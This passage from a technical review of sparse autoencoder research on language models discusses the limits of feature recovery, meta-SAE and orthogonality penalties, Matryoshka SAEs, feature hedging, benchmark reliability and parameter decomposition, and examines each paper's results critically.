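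The stability score is also narrower than a test of uniqueness. It measures whether an activation has only one description in a given dictionary, and a different dictionary could score equally well. Similarly, the theorem on finding atoms shows that an SAE with the atoms as its decoder directions can reconstruct every activation exactly, but not that training produces that SAE.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that the true features are active independently of one another and study a simple SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, with no offsets or sparsity penalty. This SAE recovers the true features in general only if they are so sparse that almost every input has at most one active feature.

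One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first has its own axis, and the other two lie at opposite ends of a second axis. When the three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite pair nearly cancels. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first and the third disappears. With three features spaced evenly around a circle, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0 for strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

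In both cases the SAE's dictionary directions are exactly right, but it still misidentifies which features are present, so the error is in its description of the activation. In the first example, no encoder could do better from that activation alone, because strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 on the second axis produce the same vector as strengths of 0.2 and 0.

The atomic theory excludes this situation because two opposite directions sum to zero, which violates its separation condition. The two results are compatible because Peng and colleagues assume that the activation determines the features, while Cui and colleagues show what happens when features interfere too much for that to hold.

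Extreme sparsity isn't necessary if the features interfere less and the SAE has a threshold. In Hu and colleagues' theorem, several atoms can be active as long as the weakest is strong enough to stand out from the interference. With 8 active atoms and overlaps of at most 0.02, the weakest must be more than 30% as strong as the strongest. A weak feature in a text that activates many others could fail to meet that condition even if the dictionary contains its exact direction.

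## Training dictionaries to hold separable parts or several levels of detail

Most of the dictionaries examined so far were trained only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity. If this training produces compounds, one remedy is to change it. Levinson discourages compounds by penalising latents that a meta-SAE can rebuild. Matryoshka SAEs instead train small and large dictionaries together inside one SAE, to keep both general and specific latents. Both approaches improve some measurements, but it is harder to tell whether they bring a dictionary closer to canonical units, because each adds settings that a person has to choose.

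### Penalising what a meta-SAE can rebuild

Leask and colleagues trained their meta-SAE on a finished dictionary, so nothing it found could change that dictionary. Levinson trains the two together. Each latent *i* in the main SAE receives a penalty

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where **d̂**ᵢ is the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of the decoder direction **d**ᵢ. The average penalty over all *m* latents, multiplied by a strength λ₂, joins the ordinary loss:

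$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

The penalty is 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly, and it shrinks as the error grows, at a rate set by σ². Decoder directions usually have length 1, so the meta-SAE could get a squared error of 1 by outputting zero, and its error rarely exceeds that. With σ² = 1, the penalty therefore rarely falls below about 0.37.

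Training alternates between the two SAEs. For ten steps, the main SAE trains on the language model's activations with the penalty included, while the meta-SAE stays fixed. For the next five steps, the meta-SAE trains on the current decoder directions. Because the meta-SAE counts as a constant during the first phase, the penalty pushes each decoder direction along

$$-\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,p_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i)$$

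The penalty pushes each latent toward the part of its direction that the meta-SAE did not rebuild, and so away from what it shares with other latents. The meta-SAE then adapts to the new directions, and the cycle repeats. The push is strongest when the squared error is σ²/2, so with σ² = 1 the method acts mostly on latents that the meta-SAE half rebuilds. A latent that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly gets no push, because the penalty peaks there and its slope is zero.

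In the earlier example of 20 scientists, each scientist's direction mixes a shared component with a personal one. A meta-latent for "scientist" rebuilds the shared component, so the penalty strengthens the personal one. The activations still contain the shared component, so the SAE now needs a separate latent for it. This improves the dictionary if the SAE created the mixture, but makes it less faithful if the language model itself mixes the components. The formula has no term to distinguish the two cases.

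### Results on GPT-2 Large

Levinson tested the penalty on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with a main SAE of 20,480 latents (64 active per token) and a meta-SAE of 1,800 meta-latents (8 active per direction). An identical SAE without the penalty served as the baseline. The main measurement is the φ coefficient, which is the correlation between two on-off variables. It is 1 if two latents always fire together, 0 if they fire independently and negative if they tend to avoid each other. Levinson ignores the sign and averages over all pairs of latents, about 209 million of them. The table gives the change in this mean co-occurrence, and in the reconstruction loss, for nine settings:

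| Change in | Strength λ₂ | σ² = 0.3 | σ² = 1.0 | σ² = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean co-occurrence | 0.1 | −1.9% | −3.8% | −3.5% |
| Mean co-occurrence | 0.3 | −1.5% | −7.5% | −4.4% |
| Mean co-occurrence | 1.0 | +3.8% | +2.8% | +2.6% |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.1 | +2.0% | +3.5% | +1.8% |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.3 | +5.5% | +9.3% | +5.7% |
| Reconstruction loss | 1.0 | +13.1% | +19.6% | +13.5% |

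The setting with λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1.0 gave the largest reduction, and Levinson used it for the remaining tests. Replacing GPT-2's activations with this SAE's reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the baseline SAE.

The latents also became slightly easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then had to tell real examples from ones with the most important words replaced at random. On this test, 0 is chance accuracy and 1 is perfect accuracy. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, or 7.6%. With about 20,000 matched pairs of latents, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the latent trained with the penalty scored higher in only 51.6% of the pairs, so the typical latent hardly changed.

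The 7.5% reduction in co-occurrence depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The baseline SAE has a mean of 2.27 × 10⁻³, which puts the penalised SAE at about 2.10 × 10⁻³. Levinson also trained four independent ordinary SAEs, which averaged 2.15 × 10⁻³ with a spread of only 0.01 × 10⁻³. The paper cites this small spread as evidence that the reduction isn't noise, but it doesn't explain why its own baseline is 0.12 × 10⁻³ above the average of the other four, twelve times the spread. The baseline may have been an unusual run, or the two measurements may have differed in some way. Compared with the four independent SAEs, the reduction is about 2%, and the other eight settings in the table are all worse than an ordinary SAE.

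In the table, raising λ₂ from 0.3 to 1.0 pushes co-occurrence above the baseline at every value of σ², which contradicts the paper's description of the effect as also growing steadily with the strength of the penalty. Levinson attributes the failure to an overly strong penalty, which separates directions whose overlap reflects real structure in the data. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that some latents a meta-SAE can rebuild are fine as they are, and the method cannot identify them.

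Low co-occurrence is also a doubtful sign of atomicity, because a dictionary of compounds can score better than a dictionary of their parts. This happens in the network with three colours and three shapes if all nine combinations are equally common. With six separate latents, two colours never appear together (φ = −0.5), nor do two shapes, while a colour and a shape are independent (φ = 0), so the mean size of φ is 0.2. With nine latents, one for each coloured shape, every pair has φ = −0.125, so the mean size of φ is 0.125.

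Absorption can also lower the score, because a latent for "starts with S" that stops firing on "short" no longer co-occurs with the latent for "short". Levinson doesn't report an absorption rate or the more direct check of training a new meta-SAE on the finished dictionary and measuring how much of the dictionary it can reconstruct.

The results on Gemma 2 9B are tentative, as Levinson emphasises. The SAEs had 65,536 latents and had not finished training. Changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed, and the strongest penalty again did harm. The setting that worked best on GPT-2 raised the description score by 8.6% on about 1,000 random latents, the only clear gain among the six settings.

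### Splitting "too" and "cookies"

Levinson illustrates the method with words that have several uses. In each case, one latent in the ordinary SAE corresponds to two or three in the penalised SAE:

| Word and model | Score of the ordinary latent | Latents under the penalty, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| "too", GPT-2 Large | 0.727 | "too hot" (0.681); "me too" (0.174) |
| "let", GPT-2 Large | 0.641 | suggestions (0.646); changes of topic (0.273); permission (0.497) |
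| "cookies", Gemma 2 9B | 0.493 | baking (0.548); web privacy (0.345); web tracking (0.541) |
| "flash", Gemma 2 9B | 0.602 | sudden events (0.363); Adobe Flash (0.725) |

The Adobe Flash latent is a good result because it is dedicated to a rare but distinct meaning and has a high score. For "too", both new latents score lower than the one they replace, and the "me too" latent scores much lower, even though a latent with a single clear meaning should be easier to describe.

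The splits are also less clean than the labels suggest. The paper gives the correlation between the ordinary latent and each new one, as 0.710 and 0.799 for "too". For any three variables *S*, *A* and *B*, the correlations must satisfy

$$r_{AB} \ge r_{SA}\,r_{SB} - \sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}$$

so the two "too" latents have a correlation of at least 0.14 with each other. For "cookies", the baking latent and the web privacy latent must correlate at 0.32 or more, so they often fire on the same tokens. The figures for "let" are compatible with a clean split. (The paper gives the correlations without their signs. This calculation takes them as positive, since the latents respond to the same word.)

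These examples resemble ordinary feature splitting, which a wider dictionary produces without any penalty. If the latents for "too hot" and "me too" share a component for the word "too", each combines the word with one of its uses, like the latents for "talk" as a noun and "talk" in the imperative. The penalty should discourage such combinations.

### Pushing pairs of directions apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, use a simpler penalty that needs no meta-SAE. For each latent, they find the most similar other decoder direction and square the cosine similarity:

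$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\max_{j\neq i}\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\right)^2$$

Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would take about two billion comparisons per training step, so the training method randomly divides the latents into eight groups at each step and compares only within groups. It adds the result to the loss with a weight of 0.25.

The two penalties treat compounds differently. A latent that combines *n* perpendicular parts equally has a cosine similarity of 1/√*n* with each part, so the pairwise penalty is 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two parts and 0.17 for six. A meta-SAE with a meta-latent for each part could rebuild the compound completely, as long as it can activate *n* meta-latents at once. Levinson's penalty is therefore better suited to detecting a latent like the one for Einstein, which overlaps a little with many things. The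 pairwise penalty separates two similar latents even if no other latent shares what they have in common. A small meta-dictionary would usually have no room for a component that only two latents share.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 70 active latents per token, Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption in their SAE than in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. A meta-SAE also explained 15% less of the variance in their SAE's decoder directions. The drop in absorption is the better evidence because the training doesn't target it directly, whereas it does push the decoder directions apart, so they will be harder for a meta-SAE to rebuild from shared parts.

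In one example, a latent in the ordinary SAE fires only on the word "Queen". Its direction is close to the sum of two latents in the new SAE, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. The ordinary latent had absorbed the general concept on this word, and the new SAE represents it separately.

The causal evidence is weaker. The ordinary SAE, the orthogonal SAE and the Matryoshka SAE scored about the same on RAVEL's fact-editing test, so making the directions more separate did not make it easier to change one fact without changing the others.

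Korznikov and colleagues also found that 9% of their latents had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every latent in the ordinary SAE. They count these as newly discovered features, but the penalty could have produced them by pushing directions into parts of the space that an ordinary SAE doesn't need.

Both methods build in a preference for directions that overlap little. In Levinson's version, someone has to choose λ₂, σ², the number of meta-latents and how many can be active. Levinson makes the meta-dictionary about 9% the size of the main one, following the earlier meta-SAE work, and doesn't test other sizes. If the penalty uncovered a fixed set of atoms, the same latents should appear across a range of these settings and under different random seeds. Neither paper reports matching its latents across settings or seeds.

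### Training several dictionary sizes at once

With an ordinary SAE, researchers have to choose between a small dictionary, which misses specific latents, and a large one, which damages the general latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda proposed a way around the choice in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A Matryoshka SAE, which they named after Russian nesting dolls, has one list of latents and several cut-off points in it. The latents before each cut-off must be able to rebuild the activation without the rest:

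$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big)\Big\|^2$$

The full loss also has a term that keeps latents from going unused. 𝓜 is the list of cut-offs, which for Gemma 2 2B were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents take part in all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 take part only in the largest. Because one reconstruction uses only the first 2,048 latents, the SAE has to use them for things that come up often, so they tend to be general.

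The paper's main example of what this prevents comes from a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents trained on this model, a single latent fires on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name has its own latent. Someone who examined only the larger SAE might conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name.

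A simplified calculation shows why nesting helps. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is a "female" direction plus a "Lily" direction, both of length 1 and perpendicular. The "female" latent is in a small dictionary and the "Lily" latent appears only in a larger one:

| On the word "Lily" | "Female" latent off | "Female" latent on |
|---|---|---|
| What the "Lily" latent adds | female + Lily | Lily |
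| Active latents | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error of the larger dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error of the small dictionary | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE trains only one dictionary. It can rebuild the activation perfectly with the "female" latent on or off, but absorption, which switches that latent off, uses one fewer active latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, switching it off adds 1 to the error of every dictionary that contains the "female" latent but not the "Lily" latent. This added error can outweigh the benefit of using one fewer latent.

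However, if a general latent and its special case lie between the same two cut-offs, every reconstruction includes either both or neither, so the loss penalizes absorption no more than an ordinary SAE's loss does. In the Gemma dictionary, more than half of the latents lie after the last inner cut-off, so the loss doesn't discourage absorption among them.

### How well nesting works

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a feature could appear only if its parent did. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, meaning that parent latents stopped firing when a child was active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered both the features' directions and their firing patterns almost perfectly. The conditions were favorable, since the data had as many dimensions as features, the SAE had exactly 20 latents, and the researchers tuned its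 sparsity to the true value.

On TinyStories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a "female words" latent without holes, alongside separate latents for "Lily", "Sue" and female names in general. This is one example, but the Gemma experiments measure the same effect on a larger scale. With 65,536 latents and 40 active per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
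| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nesting therefore removed about nine tenths of the measured absorption and lowered reconstruction by two percentage points. When the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into Gemma, its next-token loss was about the same for both designs, at least with larger numbers of active latents. Training the nested design took about 50% longer. However, the absorption test covers only first-letter features, which are common and general. They are likely to end up in the smallest dictionary, where the nested loss protects them most.

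The Matryoshka SAE also did better at isolating concepts. In one test, researchers train a classifier on data where profession and gender always go together, then switch off the latents for gender and measure how well the classifier identifies professions. Matryoshka SAEs scored well above the other designs on this test. They improved or held steady on most tests as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers can list the relevant features of the board in advance.

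The comparison in *OrtSAE* confirms the pattern on layer 20 of two models, with 70 active latents per token:

| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Decoder variance a meta-SAE explains | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 84.3% | 49.0% | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 81.1% | 34.9% | 0.015 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 83.6% | 34.0% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 76.9% | 46.1% | 0.148 |
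| Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka | 72.2% | 32.3% | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 76.2% | 31.6% | 0.070 |

Nesting reduces absorption the most but also worsens reconstruction the most. The orthogonality penalty reduces decomposability about as much as nesting does and worsens reconstruction much less, but it leaves more absorption.

### What nesting leaves unsolved

The small dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE can mix related features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents does this because it lowers reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has only one latent, and a child feature appears in 20% of the cases where its parent appears. A latent for the parent alone leaves an average squared error of 0.20 per case. Adding 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent lowers the error to 0.15. In the paper's toy experiment, the SAE learned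 a mixture of about this size. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing, because the child never appears without the parent, so the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

Chanin and colleagues looked for this hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and measuring how much of the new latents' directions was removed from the old ones. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and some remained at 65,536. The smallest dictionary in the Gemma Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, so its general latents probably contain parts of more specific ones.

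Hedging adds some of the child to the parent latent and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave each nested dictionary an adjustable weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the result almost perfect. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked, and even the best one mixed the most common child into the parent latent and absorbed the rarest. Real features differ in frequency at least this much, so a correct balance would need a separate weight for each latent. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores, but not all, compared with equal weights.

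*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on synthetic activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about two thirds of the features arranged in hierarchies. Of five SAE designs, each trained with 4,096 latents, Matryoshka SAEs identified the true features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. The design with the best reconstructions was bad at finding the features. The nesting in Matryoshka SAEs thus brings latents closer to features that exist in the data.

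But 0.88 is well below the 0.974 that simple classifiers reached on the most common features when given the correct labels. The synthetic features were built as linear directions, so nonlinear features can't explain the gap. The SAEs' small size may explain part of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept them small because, they argue, real SAEs also have fewer latents than there are true features.

Nesting does not necessarily produce a rich hierarchy either. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained SAEs on image embeddings and linked two latents as parent and child when one almost always fired along with the other. An ordinary TopK SAE gave 225 groups, each made up of a parent and its children. The SAE with nested dictionary sizes gave only 99, with almost nothing below the second level, and its latents were mostly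 abstract. A variant that nests sparsity levels instead of dictionary sizes gave 1,372 groups and more than a thousand latents at the third level or deeper. These counts depend on the rule for linking latents, and the results may differ for text.

The same study found a milder form of absorption that nesting doesn't remove. A parent latent may stay active when its child fires, but its activation weakens as the child's grows stronger. The usual absorption test can miss this because it mainly checks whether the parent is active. The strength of the "female words" latent could therefore still mislead a researcher who uses it to measure how strongly the model represents that concept.

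The loss also doesn't record which latents belong together. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that Matryoshka SAEs and other earlier hierarchical designs don't identify parents and children. The cut-offs place "female words" before "Lily" in the list, but the researcher has to work out the connection from when the two latents fire.

Different training runs may still give different latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to extract a stable core from a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B. After each training run, they took the smallest of the nested dictionaries and kept the latents that together accounted for 90% of its estimated influence on Gemma's next-token loss. They then started a new run with those latents' encoder directions frozen. They did seven runs, and 197 latents were among those kept after both of the last two.

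The 197 core latents may not be canonical units, because each run inherited its encoder directions from the one before. Their survival shows that they stayed useful, but not that an independent run would have found them. The size of the core would probably also change with the 90% threshold.

### Are the levels found or chosen?

The cut-offs in a Matryoshka SAE are as much a human choice as the single size of an ordinary one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues compared three, five and ten nested dictionaries. Compared with five, three gave a better next-token loss but more absorption, while ten gave slightly less absorption but a much worse next-token loss and latents that were harder to describe. They chose five as a reasonable compromise. Giving the full dictionary more weight than the inner ones also improved the next-token loss but increased absorption. These comparisons show which settings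 suit which purpose, but they don't identify a number of levels inherent to Gemma.

They also tried drawing new cut-offs at random throughout training, which removes the fixed boundaries. The results were similar, with slightly lower scores on two kinds of test. Someone still has to choose how often to draw small cut-offs, and this choice determines how strongly the SAE favours general latents.

The preference for general latents isn't arbitrary, though. The "female words" latent first appeared in an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, so nesting preserved a latent that already existed. General and specific latents can also coexist without nesting if the dictionary is wide enough and its sparsity limit is loose enough. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports 114,762 parent-child pairs in its ordinary Gemini dictionary of 131,072 latents. These results suggest that at least some of the levels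 reflect structure in the model's representations, and that nesting makes them easier to recover with fewer latents.

One could test uniqueness by training several Matryoshka SAEs with different cut-offs and matching their latents. If the same general latents appeared whatever the cut-offs, they would depend little on the chosen sizes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues compare their variants by benchmark scores, but two SAEs can have similar scores and different latents.

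## Choosing units without a canonical set

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They say researchers can either look for such units by another method or treat dictionary size as a practical choice and try several widths on the task at hand. Some of Leask's colleagues have since worked on one option or the other. Bart Bussmann and Lee Sharkey helped develop a method that divides a model's weights instead of its activations, and Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from reverse-engineering whole models.

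### Matching the width to the task

A task usually needs units at one level of detail. Suppose someone wants to detect French text with a single latent. A narrow SAE may have only a latent for Romance languages, which also fires on Spanish. A very wide one may have separate latents for French recipes and French legal prose, each of which misses most French text. Some width in between works best, but finding only the recipes would require a different width. On this view, it makes sense to keep several SAEs because no single size is right for every task.

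Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on two measures. In sparse probing, researchers pick the few latents that best separate one class of texts from the rest, train a simple classifier on those latents, and record its accuracy on new texts. No single width was best across the eight datasets. In targeted probe perturbation, researchers train one classifier per class on the model's activations, then switch off the latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is high if that classifier gets much worse and the others don't, so it should measure how well an SAE isolates a concept. Scores generally fell as dictionaries got wider, though unevenly.

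Wide dictionaries might do worse because their latents mix concepts or because they spread each concept over more latents. Suppose the test switches off 20 latents, and a class depends on 10 latents in a narrow SAE and on 100 in a wide one. The test then removes the whole class from the narrow SAE and perhaps a fifth of it from the wide one. The wide SAE scores lower even if none of its latents mixes two classes.

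This result is now weak evidence anyway. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests. It reran each metric on the same SAE with new random seeds, compared scores with the known truth on synthetic data, and checked whether the metric could distinguish SAEs at different points in training. Targeted probe perturbation failed more than one of these checks at its usual settings. So did spurious correlation removal, the profession-and-gender test on which Matryoshka SAEs did well. Chanin advises against using either metric to evaluate SAEs.

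The sparse probing result holds up only slightly better. The sae-probes implementation of sparse probing was the most reliable metric in the audit, but even it had difficulty separating variants of the same SAE design, which include SAEs that differ only in width. If eight widths were equally good and only noise separated their scores, the chance that one of them would win on all eight datasets would be about one in two million. We should therefore expect to find no single best width whether the best width depends on the task or width makes no difference.

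The latents themselves give better evidence that width matters. For example, absorption rates are higher in wider SAEs. But there is no dependable general score for which width is better. Someone with a specific task can instead measure success on that task directly, using new texts and SAEs trained from several seeds. This is harder for a safety auditor who wants to know whether a model represents anything dangerous, because they have no labelled examples of what they are looking for.

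### Fixing the level of detail first

Zhang and Wang propose deciding what an explanation should be about before judging the dictionary. They distinguish the concepts that someone wants to explain from the units that the explanation holds responsible. A good dictionary is then one whose units match those concepts, which gives five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two units stand for the same concept |
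| Completeness | Every concept has a unit |
| Monosemanticity | No unit stands for several concepts |
| No dead units | Every unit stands for some concept |
| Per-input sparsity | Only a few units are active on any one input |

The first four together amount to a one-to-one match between units and concepts. The fifth is for the reader, who can't use an explanation with a thousand terms even if each term is clear.

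Whether a dictionary meets these criteria depends on the list of concepts, which in turn depends on what the explanation is for. In the coloured-shapes example, if the explanation is about colours and shapes, the dictionary with six latents passes. The one with nine fails because "blue" has three latents and each latent covers two concepts. If the explanation is about whole objects, the dictionary with nine latents passes and the one with six fails, because its "blue" latent covers three objects.

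The list of concepts also determines the right number of latents. A dictionary with too few must leave concepts out or make some latents cover several, and one with too many must contain dead latents or duplicates. But nobody has a full list of the concepts at any layer of a language model, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge, so nobody knows the right number. They have to rely on indirect measures, such as reconstruction error for completeness. A poor score on one of these doesn't show whether the dictionary is the wrong size or the concepts are at the wrong level of detail.

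Their most useful finding concerns which latents to check. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{j} |f_j(\mathbf{x})|}$$

In the SAEs evaluated, the ten latents that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The most dominant latents are systematically less interpretable than the others. They are also more redundant, meaning that other latents have nearly the same decoder directions.

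An average that counts every latent equally can hide the effect of a few uninterpretable latents that account for much of the activation. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, and only ten make no sense, but those ten supply 30% of the activation. By that average, 99.9% of the dictionary is interpretable, but someone reading the SAE's description of a typical input would find almost a third of it unintelligible.

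Rare latents cause a different problem for automatic scoring. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of including neither, in which case it can't test a description that covers only Socrates.

Dominance also seems to grow with sparsity. On GPT-2 Small, the leading latents were more dominant in sparser SAEs in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. Zhang and Wang ask whether a stronger sparsity constraint divides features more finely or mostly turns off the minor latents. Some of the effect is arithmetic, since the average active latent's share rises from 1% to 5% when the number of active latents falls from 100 to 20.

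The framework is a sensible way to write explanations because it makes the choice of detail explicit. Its main weakness is that people can only list concepts they already have, so the list may omit something the model represents.

### Discovering concepts nobody has listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts. They distinguish this from acting on known concepts, and think the distinction explains why some studies of SAEs are so discouraging and others so positive. Three of the five authors also wrote *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, but the argument would hold even if atoms didn't exist.

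This distinction helps explain several results. A researcher who already knows the concept can collect labelled examples and train a method for it, and SAEs often perform worse than such methods. In the tests on city facts, for instance, the supervised method separated country from continent far better than any SAE did. Researchers can't collect labelled examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so there are far fewer alternatives to SAEs for finding such concepts. Peng and colleagues propose uses in auditing, fairness, safety, and the social and health sciences.

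A hospital might want to know why some patients return soon after discharge. A researcher could run the discharge notes through a language model and an SAE, look for latents that predict readmission, and read the notes on which those latents fire. If one latent seems to respond to patients who live alone, the researcher can label a new set of notes for whether the patient lives alone and check whether this predicts readmission. This check doesn't involve the SAE. Another dictionary might have suggested other hypotheses, but that doesn't affect whether this one is true. Duplicate latents only take up some of the researcher's time.

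Incomplete dictionaries limit this use, because a search may miss a concept that has no latent. Failing to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, which is why Lewis Smith doesn't trust SAEs to rule out dangerous features.

If the latent merges two concepts and actually fires on elderly patients who live alone, the researcher may credit living alone with an effect that comes from age. Labelling the two properties separately would expose the mistake, if the researcher notices there are two. Split concepts are harder to detect. If a wide dictionary divides "lives alone" equally among ten latents, each fires on a tenth of the relevant notes, and the researcher needs roughly ten times as many notes for any one of them to stand out.

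So width still matters for discovery, but researchers don't have to choose a single width. They can search several dictionaries and pool the hypotheses, since the dictionaries don't need to agree. Pooling produces more candidates, some of which will look good by chance, so the check on new data has to be stricter.

### Looking for units in the weights

An SAE describes a model's activations, which change with every input. Parameter decomposition instead tries to find units in the weights, which stay fixed after training and compute each layer's activations from the previous layer's. Two versions appeared in 2025 and worked mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the method to a small but complete language model.

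They write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple parts called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_c$$

A subcomponent measures how far the input **x** points along **v** and adds that much of **u** to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows superposition. Any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the real weights goes into a remainder, which training keeps small.

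A second network estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent at each token, as a number *g* from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, so that the model needs as few subcomponents as possible, while keeping its output the same when the unneeded ones are removed. The output must stay the same when they are wholly or partly removed in any combination, with each subcomponent at any strength between its *g* and 1. Testing every combination would take far too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues try some at random and use an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones. Training therefore includes a causal test, whereas an SAE's loss involves only reconstruction and sparsity.

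Requiring that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination should also prevent splitting. Suppose a matrix that passes a two-dimensional plane through unchanged is divided into 24 parts, each of which reads and writes one of 24 evenly spaced directions in the plane. For an input along one of these directions, the matching part alone gives the right output. But the output must also be right when the 23 unneeded parts are left on, and with all 24 on, it is 12 times too long. Making every part a twelfth as strong corrects the total, but then the matching part alone gives only a twelfth of the output. Two parts on perpendicular axes pass both tests. An SAE has no such requirement, so it can keep splitting the plane into more directions.

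The experiments support this. The researchers decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, using 38,912 available subcomponents, and then repeated the process with half, twice and four times as many. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. The researchers also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. These used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. The stable number of active subcomponents is the method's strongest result on canonical units, because the GPT-2 SAEs showed no comparable levelling off.

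The experiment only compares large decompositions with larger ones, since even the smallest run had about 19,500 subcomponents available, nearly three times as many as it used. An equal count also doesn't mean that the subcomponents are the same, so establishing uniqueness would require matching them across runs. The count also depends on the criterion for being in use. By average importance, the main decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents in use.

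The subcomponents seem to correspond to real computation. Attention heads are the model's built-in parts for moving information between positions in the text. In one attention layer, removing a single subcomponent sharply reduced attention to the most recent tokens in several heads at once. Researchers who treated each head as a unit would have split this computation across several units.

A decomposition should also account for the model's behaviour with only the parts it needs, and here the results are much weaker:

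| Subcomponents switched on | Next-token loss | Share of training compute needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model performed equally well. About 205 subcomponents per token have an importance above zero, and a model that runs on those alone is only as good as the original was after 12% of its training. The loss is lower when the other, supposedly unneeded subcomponents are on at random strengths, so they probably still contribute something. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE gave about 10%, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

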